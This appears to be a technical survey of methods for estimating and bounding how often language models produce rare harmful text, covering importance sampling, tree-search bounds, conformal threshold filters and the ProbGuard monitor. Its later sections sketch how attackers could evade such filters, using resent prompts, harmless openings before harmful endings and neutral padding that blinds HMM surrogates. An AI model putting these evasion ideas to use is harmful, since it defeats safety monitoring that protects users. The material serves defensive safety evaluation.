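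When a run misses the text, its ratios look well behaved and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.00014, so nothing in the run shows that the true value is seven standard errors from the estimate. Reducing the typical error to 10% would now take about 11 million draws, compared with about 33,000 for plain sampling. Importance sampling with a poor proposal can therefore be much worse than using no surrogate.

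Such gaps are likely in long texts because the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The LTLA results suggested a divergence of at least 29 nats between GPT-2 Large and a standard HMM over 32 tokens. If the divergence among harmful texts is about as large, the harmful texts that GPT-2 typically generates make up only about e⁻²⁹ of the surrogate's harmful draws, and it would take about four trillion draws to see one. So the published HMMs are probably useless as proposals if they have to generate the texts themselves.

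### Letting the language model write

The surrogate can instead guide the language model while the language model writes. This is the steering used by systems like Ctrl-G, but aimed at the harm event, so each candidate token's weight is the risk value after it. Write d for the resulting distribution and Z_t for the average risk value after token t, taken over the language model's own next-token probabilities. For every finished text in A,

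p(y)/d(y) = r₀ × (Z₁/r₀) × (Z₂/r₁) × … × (Zₙ/rₙ₋₁)

The average of this quantity over texts drawn from d is p(A). The quantity is the surrogate's first estimate, r₀, multiplied by one correction factor per token. In the worked step for the expected-risk rule, the current risk value was 0.02 and the language model's expected next value was 0.0485, so that token's correction factor would be 2.4.

If the surrogate matched the language model, every correction would be 1 and each draw would give the exact answer. The language model chooses the words, so the surrogate's errors about grammar and word choice have little effect, and only errors in the risk values matter. Suppose the logarithms of the corrections vary independently from token to token and roughly follow a bell curve. For a typical error of 10%, an estimate over 32 tokens then needs about 40 draws if their standard deviation is 0.1,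 and about 300,000 if it is 0.5.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* why the perfect guide can't be computed in practice. It is the language model's own probability p(A | text so far). Before the first token, this equals p(A), so computing the guide requires solving the original problem. Training a network to predict this probability is also difficult when harm is rare, because an event with probability one in a million appears about once in a million training texts. An HMM avoids this difficulty because fitting it doesn't involve the harm event, but its risk values may still be poor.

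### A lower bound from Markov's inequality

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low without any warning, but it is unlikely to be far too high. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The estimate is never negative and its average is p(A), so with confidence 1 − δ,

p(A) ≥ δ × the estimate

For 95% confidence, this means dividing the estimate by 20. In the case with four texts, an estimate of 0.002 gives a lower bound of 0.0001 on p(A). With the fifth text added, a run with an estimate of 1.002 would give a lower bound of 0.05, which is higher than p(A). But that happens in only one run in a thousand, well within the 5% allowed.

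The bound holds however poorly the surrogate q fits. If q assigns zero probability to some harmful texts, the average of the estimate falls below p(A) and the inequality still holds. The method also works when a judge defines harm. The program draws texts that satisfy the proxy event, has the judge read them, and counts the ratio as zero for any text the judge finds harmless. This gives a lower bound on the probability of texts that satisfy the proxy event and that the judge finds harmful, and therefore on the probability of all texts the judge finds harmful.

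Dividing by 20 makes the lower bound looser than necessary, and splitting the draws into independent batches gives a tighter one. With five batches, each estimate has a probability of at most 0.55 of exceeding p(A)/0.55, so the probability that all five exceed it is at most about 5%. Therefore, 0.55 times the smallest of the five estimates is also a lower bound on p(A) with 95% confidence, provided we fix the number of batches in advance.

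### Why the upper bound needs a cap

No similar trick gives an upper bound. A thousand draws usually look the same whether or not the fifth text exists, even though the language model could give that text a probability of 0.001 or 0.5. To get an upper bound, we have to know that no ratio is larger than some M.

Suppose we knew that M = 15 in the case with four texts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, then gives an error margin of about 0.0006 for a thousand draws, so p(A) is at most 0.0026 with 95% confidence. The cap alone gives a bound of M × q(A) = 0.015, so the samples tighten it about sixfold. If M were a million, the error margin would be 39, and the bound would be useless because a probability is never more than 1.

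Nobody can prove a useful limit on how many times more probable a text is under a neural language model than under an HMM surrogate. But if we draw half of the texts from the language model and half from the surrogate, no text is more than twice as probable under the language model as under this mixture. A harmful text that the surrogate almost never generates will still turn up only in the language model's half. After k draws, the upper bound on the probability of harmful text can't fall below about 6/k, compared with 3/k when all the draws come from the language model.

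### Importance sampling on real language models

According to Angell and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Boyd and colleagues on predictive queries used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of events such as certain tokens occurring in a given order. An automaton can check such events, so an HMM can also sum over them.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random prompt would lead a transformer to output a particular token. The transformers had one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came from the prompt rather than from sampling. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about four billion runs per model and type of prompt. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

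Two of the methods use importance sampling, which favors prompts that make the token more likely. The other two fit a simple distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimate the rare probability from it, much as a surrogate would. The more elaborate of these splits the network's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was generally more accurate.

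This is a reason to be cautious about the tail of a fitted distribution, though the experiment used very small models and prompts made of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton remain interested in fitted distributions because they can give a nonzero estimate even if nobody has found an example of the behaviour, whereas importance sampling needs actual examples.

Angell and colleagues returned to a fixed prompt and random answers. Their proposal was an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They mixed in some of the original model's probability for each token so that the proposal could write everything the original can. This keeps the ratio of the original model's probability to the proposal's finite, but with a 10% share of the original model, the ratio for a 32-token answer could still be as high as 10³².

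Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Another test used harmless questions that might elicit flattery or invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage grew as the behaviour became rarer.

The comparison covers only moderately rare harm, because the reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per request and the researchers left out requests whose samples contained no harm. Some of their estimates are for much rarer harm. For one request to Phi-4, they report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which rises to 0.0015 with a different wording. Plain sampling can confirm only the larger number, and a proposal that missed the main kind of harmful answer could give an equally small estimate.

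Yang and colleagues checked estimates for much rarer events against independent reference values. They trained an altered copy of the language model to produce the event and adjusted the training when a few large ratios began to dominate. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For events that depend on certain tokens appearing, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

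Individual estimates were still rough. For GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 128 samples gave an error whose 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. Yang and colleagues chose the 95th percentile over the average squared error because rare, enormous errors dominate that average, and a finite set of test runs can miss them. Their check on the ratios during training can also miss these errors, since it uses only texts that the proposal has already produced.

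### Adding up harmful branches

Search avoids random ratios. All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a guaranteed lower bound on p(A), and its usefulness depends only on how much probability those branches have.

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of partial answers using a score that combines a partial answer's probability with how closely the network's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. They calculate that resemblance from 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples. At each step, the program expands the partial answer with the highest score, keeping only the K most probable next tokens. It uses half of its budget on this search and the other half on completing the most promising partial answers. The bound holds even if the score is bad, although a bad score can waste the budget.

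One test used Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 with a budget of 1,000 tokens. An answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms. With K = 10, the search found harmful answers with a total probability of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with the same budget found none and gave an interval from 0 to 0.052. The upper end of that interval is about five orders of magnitude above the total found by the search.

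The lower bound may not apply to the unrestricted model. The algorithm takes its next-token probabilities after cutting the choices to the K most probable tokens, and Nazeri and colleagues don't specify whether it rescales them to add up to 1. If it does, every branch looks more probable than it is under the unrestricted model. For example, if the ten most probable tokens hold 95% of the probability at each step, rescaling would inflate the probability of a 20-token branch by a factor of 2.8. The safest reading is that the bound applies to a decoder that also keeps only the top K tokens.

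The bounds also depend heavily on what the search happens to find. On another prompt to the same model, also at temperature 1, the bound was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ with K = 10 and 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ with K = 20, over 50 times higher. Since a low bound can mean either that harm is rare or that the search missed it, we can't use these bounds to rank prompts by safety.

Kapoor and colleagues search a much smaller tree without any guide. They keep at most two tokens per step for eight steps, which gives at most 256 partial answers, and have a language model judge each one. All four tested models refused all 100 harmful requests when giving their most probable answer, but the harmful part of the tree had a probability of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

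The tree search doesn't rescale the probabilities after dropping tokens, so the total is probability the model actually assigns, and it is a lower bound on the probability that the judge would flag the first eight tokens. It isn't strictly a lower bound for finished answers, because an answer could start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. The paper doesn't report how much probability fell outside the tree, which would have given an upper bound.

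One check used 30 of the requests in 18 prompt formats, with 100 full answers sampled for each combination. Prompts with more harm in the small tree tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model. So a tree of eight-token openings carries some information about whole answers, at least when harm is common enough to show up in 100 samples.

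### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound must account for all the probability the program hasn't explored. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by sorting the ends of the explored branches into acceptable, harmful and unresolved. The total probability of the harmful branches is the lower bound. Adding the probability of the unresolved ones gives the upper bound, since all of them might turn out to be harmful.

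A toy model that writes shell commands, some of which are forbidden, illustrates this. After eight runs of the model, the acceptable commands found have a total probability of 0.58, the forbidden ones 0.09, and the unresolved branches 0.33. The probability of a forbidden command is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. More runs can only narrow this interval.

BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order takes fewer runs to resolve every branch with a probability above a chosen tolerance. We can also bound the number of runs. Partial answers of any given length have a total probability of at most 1, so fewer than a million of them can each have a probability above one in a million. With this tolerance, the search takes at most 32 million runs for 32-token answers, which is large but feasible. The main problem is that a huge number of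 branches below the tolerance can together hold much of the probability.

In a test with Qwen3-4B on insecure code, with answers of at most 32 tokens, the unresolved probability was 0.393 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.247 at 0.001 and 0.153 at 0.0001. Across the two tasks tested this way, each tenfold reduction in tolerance took between five and seven times as many runs. If the trend continued, reducing the unresolved probability to one in a million would take 25 further tenfold reductions in tolerance and at least 10¹⁷ times as much computing.

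BEAVER also drops the least probable tokens at each step to save memory and counts them as unresolved. In the main experiments, the dropped probability averaged 0.024 for insecure code and 0.018 for toxicity. With those settings, the upper bound on harm typically can't go below about 2%, however long the search runs.

BEAVER does much better on common harm. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, and called a prompt risky if the probability of harm was above 10%. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as their sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the runs.

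That sampling method is a weak baseline because it only adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn. Its average interval for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity was 93 percentage points wide, compared with 29 for BEAVER. The full budget of 2,500 runs is enough to sample about 78 answers of 32 tokens, which give a Clopper-Pearson interval at most about 24 points wide. But BEAVER used only about 595 runs on this task, enough for 18 sampled answers and a Clopper-Pearson interval up to 48 points wide. BEAVER therefore still has an advantage, and its bounds are certain.

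Wadhwa and colleagues also built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. This comparison doesn't show which method is better for rare harm, because every prompt that counted as risky had a harm probability above 10%.

| Method | What it gives | How far we can trust it | What happens as harm gets rarer |
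|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Estimate, lower and upper bounds | Bounds hold with 95% confidence | Samples needed grow in proportion to 1/p(A) |
| Wu and Hilton | Estimate over random prompts | No bound | Importance sampling must still find examples, but a fitted distribution need not |
| Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | Estimate for one prompt | Markov's inequality adds a lower bound, but an upper bound needs a cap on the ratios | Cost depends on how well the proposal matches the model's harmful texts |
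| Nazeri and colleagues | Lower bound | Certain, at least for the top-K decoder | No fixed rate, since it depends on finding a harmful branch |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Harm found in a small tree | Lower bound for eight-token openings, as the judge labels them | Misses harm outside the tree |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Lower and upper bounds | Certain, for answers of limited length | Five to seven times the runs for each tenfold lower tolerance |

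### Where a hidden Markov model could direct the search

A search for rare harm could use an HMM to choose which branch to expand. The language model gives the exact probability of reaching a partial answer, and the HMM's risk value estimates the chance of harm from there. Their product estimates the probability of reaching that partial answer and then producing harmful text. Suppose one unresolved branch has a probability of 0.01 and a risk value of one in a million, while another has a probability of 0.00001 and a risk value of 0.1. BEAVER would expand the first, but the second has a hundred times the probability of harm by the HMM's estimate.

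The resulting bounds would be sound however bad the HMM was, because Wadhwa and colleagues' proof of soundness holds for any order of expansion. Unlike the expected-risk rule, the search also wouldn't need risk values that are consistent from one token to the next, so it could use LTLA, which keeps more of the prompt's context than an ordinary HMM does.

The evidence on search order is mixed. Wadhwa and colleagues tried a rule that favours parts of the tree where the search has already found violations. It used 1.3 to 1.7 times as many runs as their standard rule and changed the number of prompts proved risky by at most two. But they were looking for harm probabilities above 10%, which a search by probability alone finds quickly. Nazeri and colleagues' guide clearly beat plain sampling on rare harm, but they don't report a comparison with an unguided search, so we can't tell how much of the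 improvement came from the guide.

None of the works in the table uses a fitted HMM to direct sampling or search. The word-list events in Nazeri and colleagues' experiments would suit a first test, because an automaton can check them exactly. The test could compare the lower bounds from three searches with the same budget, one guided by an HMM, one by Nazeri and colleagues' internal-state score, and one by probability alone.

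An HMM would help much less with the upper bound. A tiny risk value for an unresolved branch doesn't prove that the branch is harmless, so its full probability still counts as possible harm. The search can rule out a branch without expanding it only if the automaton can't reach the harm event in the remaining tokens, and checking that doesn't require an HMM.

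## Can held-out prompts make a poor surrogate trustworthy, and does that survive an attacker?

Sampling and search bound the harm for one prompt at a time. A company that runs a chatbot may need only a claim about its traffic as a whole, for example that at most one prompt in a thousand gets past a filter and leads to a harmful answer. Such a claim doesn't require accurate risk values. The company can use the surrogate's risk value as a score and block every prompt whose score reaches a threshold. It chooses the threshold by checking how much harm gets through on held-out prompts, which weren't used to fit the surrogate.

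### Choosing a threshold

The company collects n held-out prompts from its traffic. The language model answers each prompt once, the judge labels the answers, and the surrogate scores each prompt. For any threshold, we can count the harmful passes, which are the prompts that score below the threshold but have a harmful answer.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule for such choices. Applied here, with a target rate α, it picks the highest threshold at which

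(number of harmful passes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the next prompt is a harmful pass is then at most α. With 3,000 held-out prompts and a target of 0.1%, the rule allows two harmful passes, since 3/3001 is just under 0.001. With fewer than 999 prompts, no threshold can meet that target, so the filter has to block everything.

To prove this, suppose we could also see the next prompt and its answer, and chose the highest threshold at which harmful passes make up at most a share α of all n + 1 prompts. If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it is a harmful pass with probability at most α. In practice we don't know the next answer, so the real rule adds 1 to the count, as if the next prompt were a harmful pass. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one we would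 choose if we knew the answer, and lowering the threshold never adds harmful passes, so the same bound holds.

This argument uses only the order of the scores, so a surrogate that understates every risk by a factor of a billion gives the same filter as a perfectly calibrated one with the same ranking.

The same method works for a filter that tracks the risk value as the model writes and stops the answer when the value reaches the threshold. The company can record the full answers once and test every threshold on them. A lower threshold stops an answer earlier, which never adds harm as long as adding more text can't make a harmful text harmless.

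The guarantee is an average over both the held-out data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so an unlucky set of held-out prompts can produce a threshold that lets through more than α. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on medical images, using 1,000 images to choose the threshold and aiming to miss at most 10% of the abnormal pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits missed more than 10%, though some of that spread comes from measuring the rate on only 781 images.

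### Confidence in one threshold

A company that will use a single threshold for months may prefer a guarantee about that threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides one. Its method returns a set of approved thresholds, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out data, every approved threshold has a true rate of at most α. This holds however good or bad the underlying model is.

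For each threshold, the program bounds the probability of getting no more harmful answers than were observed if the true rate were above α, and approves the threshold if that bound is at most δ. Suppose 3,000 held-out prompts pass and none has a harmful answer. If more than 0.1% of passing prompts led to harmful answers, the probability of this result would be below 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 4.97%. So we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, however badly the score is calibrated. This is the 3/k rule applied to a population of prompts instead of a single prompt. If one answer were harmful, the same guarantee would require about 4,700 passing prompts.

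Trying many thresholds on the same data creates more chances for a lucky result. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, it would take about 7,600 passing prompts without any harm to approve one of them at the 0.1% level. Fixed sequence testing doesn't need to divide δ. The program tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. It approves the first threshold whose true rate is too high with probability at most δ. Otherwise it stops there, so the chance of approving any such threshold is also at most δ. The sequence has to start at a threshold that lets enough prompts through, because 100 prompts without any harm are too few to establish a rate of 0.1%.

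The example bounds the rate of harmful answers among prompts that pass, whereas the conformal rule bounds the share of all prompts that pass and get a harmful answer. The rate among passing prompts can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, one threshold might pass 1,000 prompts with two harmful answers (0.2%), while a stricter one passes 100 prompts with one harmful answer (1%). When a stricter setting can increase the loss, conformal risk control can fail by an arbitrary amount, as its developers show with a counterexample. Learn then Test has no such restriction, but it requires independent prompts from one distribution, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the conformal approach to losses that can rise as the setting gets stricter, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization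 of e-closure* (2026) describes how to strengthen existing rules under the same assumptions.

### The price of a poor score

A poor surrogate makes the filter block more harmless prompts, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Suppose 100 of 10,000 held-out prompts have harmful answers and the target for harmful passes is 0.1% of all prompts. The conformal rule then allows nine harmful passes. If the surrogate ranks all the harmful cases highest, the filter blocks 91 prompts, all with harmful answers. If the scores are random, the filter must block about 91% of all prompts, including some 9,000 harmless ones.

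With random scores, about 1% of the prompts that pass still lead to harm, and the filter meets its target only by refusing to answer most people. Setting a target for the rate of harm among passing prompts prevents this. Random scores can't lower that rate, so Learn then Test would almost certainly approve no threshold, and the company would learn that its surrogate is useless as a filter. Nobody seems to have published this test for a hidden Markov model.

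To show that at most one in a million passing prompts gets a harmful answer, the company needs to test about three million passing held-out prompts and find no harmful answers. But it only has to do this once for its whole traffic, not once per prompt.

### What has to stay the same

The guarantee holds only if the new prompts come from the same source as the held-out ones. A filter tested on English questions about cooking has no guarantee for questions in another language or about chemistry. Learn then Test also requires the held-out prompts to be independent, so a hundred rewordings of each of thirty requests don't count as 3,000 independent prompts.

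The language model, its decoding settings and the surrogate have to stay fixed too. A higher temperature or an updated model can change the answers without changing the scores. After such a change, the company needs new answers and verdicts but can reuse the prompts.

The guarantee concerns one judge's verdicts, and judges differ a lot. *ProbGuard* compares several on a public safety dataset. Of the responses that the dataset labels safe, GPT-5 flagged 41.4%, while a small judge trained for the paper flagged 5.8%. A bound based on one of these judges therefore gives little evidence of the rate that the other would find.

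Even when all the conditions hold, the rate is an average over prompts, so a few prompts may still lead to harm every time. A company can get separate bounds for groups of prompts that it defines in advance, such as medical questions, but each group needs enough held-out prompts of its own. In one result, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* corrects a model's predictions so that their average within each group is close to the average outcome, but the permitted error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so smaller groups get weaker guarantees. A single prompt is too rare to get a useful bound this way.

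### Learning the risk directly

If the score doesn't have to come from an exact sum, a neural network might provide a better one. ProbGuard, published in August 2026, learns to predict the probability that a partial answer will end up unsafe. To create the training data, its developers had language models write the first 5 to 15 tokens of answers to 3,000 harmful prompts, then sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens from each opening. They trained the network to predict the share of each opening's continuations that their judge labelled unsafe.

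The network takes as input the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step, with their probabilities. It converts these tokens into its own vocabulary, so one network can serve several language models. The main version has eight billion parameters, about as many as the models it monitors.

The table gives results ten tokens into answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to prompts from the PKU dataset. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the share of unsafe continuations. The calibration error is the average gap between the mean prediction and the mean share when the predictions are grouped into ten ranges. Lower is better for both.

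| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.0141 | 0.0249 |
| ProbGuard trained on tokens instead of probabilities | 0.0159 | 0.0179 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream, the best rival | 0.1151 | 0.0979 |

Across three language models and three datasets, ProbGuard had the best result on 17 of the 18 measures. The exception was calibration error for one Llama model on one dataset, where a method called ShieldHead was slightly better.

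Most of the advantage seems to come from what ProbGuard learns to predict. The version trained on tokens alone does nearly as well as the full one on Qwen3-8B and has a lower calibration error. Many rivals learned to classify texts as safe or unsafe, so their scores were not meant to match the share of unsafe continuations. ProbGuard also learned from the same kind of sampled shares that the test uses.

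Sixteen samples are too few to measure rare harm. The measured share of unsafe continuations can change only in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and a partial answer with a true risk of 1% yields no unsafe continuations 85% of the time. Shares based on 16 samples had a typical error of 0.071 compared with shares based on 128. The square of that error is 0.005, so sampling noise could account for about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score on this test.

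In principle, a network can learn smaller risks by averaging over many similar openings. But even if the training data covered all three language models and every length from 5 to 15 tokens, it would contain only about 1.6 million continuations, enough to expect one or two cases of a one-in-a-million harm. The Brier score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because predicting zero for a risk of one in a thousand adds only a millionth to the score.

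ProbGuard also did well against jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Its developers ran six known attack methods on two sets of 100 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 24% to 62% of the requests. When ProbGuard could stop the answer after ten tokens, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of either set, and nine of the 1,200 attempts (0.75%) succeeded overall. With Llama-Guard3, the best rival on average, 2.4% succeeded.

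With 100 requests per test, one success is compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.4%. The developers chose the blocking threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms on validation data, a method that gives no finite-sample guarantee. They could have used Learn then Test instead, since it accepts any score. The attack results don't show how many harmless prompts the same threshold would block.

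All six attacks are earlier methods aimed at the language model, and the paper describes none designed to keep ProbGuard's score low. An attacker who knew the filter decides after ten tokens could look for prompts that produce a harmless opening and a harmful ending.

### When someone chooses the prompts

The statistical guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, so it fails against an attacker. If no prompt is more than W times as common in the new traffic as in the old, the rate of harmful passes is at most W times the old rate. With an old rate of 0.1% and W = 10, the limit is 1%. But an attacker can send one prompt over and over. If that prompt made up one in ten million of the old traffic, W is close to ten million, and the limit is far above 100% and therefore useless.

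Finding such a prompt may not take skill. If 0.1% of passing prompts lead to harm, someone who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts that pass has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. They can send that prompt again and share it with others. The original bound was correct for ordinary traffic, but the prompt would now make up a larger share of the traffic.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable, such as data that drift over time. An attacker is harder to allow for because they can react to the filter. Adding known attacks to the held-out prompts helps with those attacks, in the proportions in which the company adds them, but the next attack may look different. Some guarantees enforced by a decoder, such as a ban on listed phrases, hold for every prompt, including an attacker's, because their proofs make no assumption about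 where the prompts come from.

### Prompts that the surrogate can't tell apart

An attacker may find it especially easy to make a hidden Markov model underestimate risk. Two prompts that lead to the same belief and automaton state get the same risk value, even if the language model refuses one and complies with the other. Updating the belief on each token of the answer separates the prompts only once the answers differ, because the same tokens change both beliefs in the same way. By then, the language model may already be writing the harmful text.

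The two-state example shows how ordinary text can hide a dangerous prompt from the surrogate. One prompt puts the surrogate in the safe state S with probability 1, and another puts it in the risky state R with probability 1. Their risk values over three tokens are 0.0247 and 0.0799. If ten neutral tokens, each equally likely in S and R, are added to both prompts, the risk values become 0.0385 and 0.0388. Each neutral token multiplies the difference between the two prompts' state probabilities by 0.6, so only 0.6% of it remains after ten. A language model can still use the text before those tokens, but that text barely affects the surrogate's risk value.

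Fitted surrogates have thousands of states and may remember more, but the one fitted to GPT-2 Large barely distinguished the fired coach from the fired employee three words later. The states' scores may also be too similar to rank prompts well. In the surrogate that Liu and colleagues fitted by squared error, the expected non-toxicity score has a standard deviation of only 0.008 across states.

Nobody appears to have published an attack that exploits this. The possibility is inferred from how HMMs work and from the log h limit on how much information a surrogate can carry about its context. That limit is an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular harmful prompt shares a belief with a harmless one. Adding neutral text should be less effective against the LTLA surrogate of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, which takes its belief from the language model's internal state. But its risk value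 is still an average of the same h stored numbers, and its developers tested it on ordinary benchmark prompts, not attacks.

### How large and how long the tests have been

Most of the evidence about fitted surrogates comes from texts of about 32 tokens and language models with at most seven billion parameters. GPT-2 Large, the most common choice, dates from 2019.

In the longest detoxification test, GPT-2 Large generated 1,000 tokens, with a 128-token LTLA lookahead at each step. The average maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and the text stayed about as fluent, with a perplexity of 13.65 compared with 13.74 for the original model. A 128-token window is enough for steering, but the risk value doesn't cover the rest of the answer. The surrogate also seems to have been trained on texts of at most 32 tokens, so its accuracy over 128 is unknown. The results don't include a standard HMM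 for comparison.

A larger case is *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (March 2026), in which a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Apple fitted an HMM to Qwen3-8B-Base as it solved mathematics problems. They sampled 1,000 answers of 500 tokens for each of 2,000 problems, about a billion tokens in total. They then used the HMM during reinforcement learning to steer answers of up to 20,480 tokens towards phrases such as "working backwards". These phrases are markers of useful reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test whether an HMM can estimate or prevent harm.

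The work does provide evidence about prompt shift. Earlier surrogates for this kind of steering learned from text sampled without a prompt. Because mathematical reasoning differs so much from ordinary text, the team deliberately fitted their HMM to the training problems instead, and found that letting it overfit to them improved control. That makes sense for training on a fixed set of problems, but a safety filter must handle prompts that nobody chose in advance.

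For each steered text, the team also recorded the ratio of its probability under the language model to its probability under steering. Importance sampling uses this ratio to correct a surrogate's estimate. A large share of the texts had ratios below 10⁻⁷. With a perfect surrogate, the ratio would equal the true probability of the phrase, so small values partly reflect phrases the model rarely uses. But texts with ratios below 10⁻⁶ included long runs of nonsense before the required phrase, which suggests the HMM often forced the phrase into places where it didn't belong.

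Scribner and colleagues gave four models a simple task with nested brackets, and all four often failed. The researchers present this as a reason to enforce rules like bracket matching during decoding. They only prompted the models and didn't fit a surrogate to any of them. The largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the surrogate experiments described here.

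We found no tests of an HMM's harm estimates on long reasoning or on models that use tools such as web browsers. With tools, a web page or a program's output can enter the text halfway through, and an attacker may have written it, but the backward table assumes that the language model writes every future token. The harm may also be in what a command does to a computer, which an automaton that reads only the text can't check. Held-out testing can still cover such systems if the judge sees the whole interaction, including what the tools did, and if the websites and files in the test resemble those the system will encounter in use.
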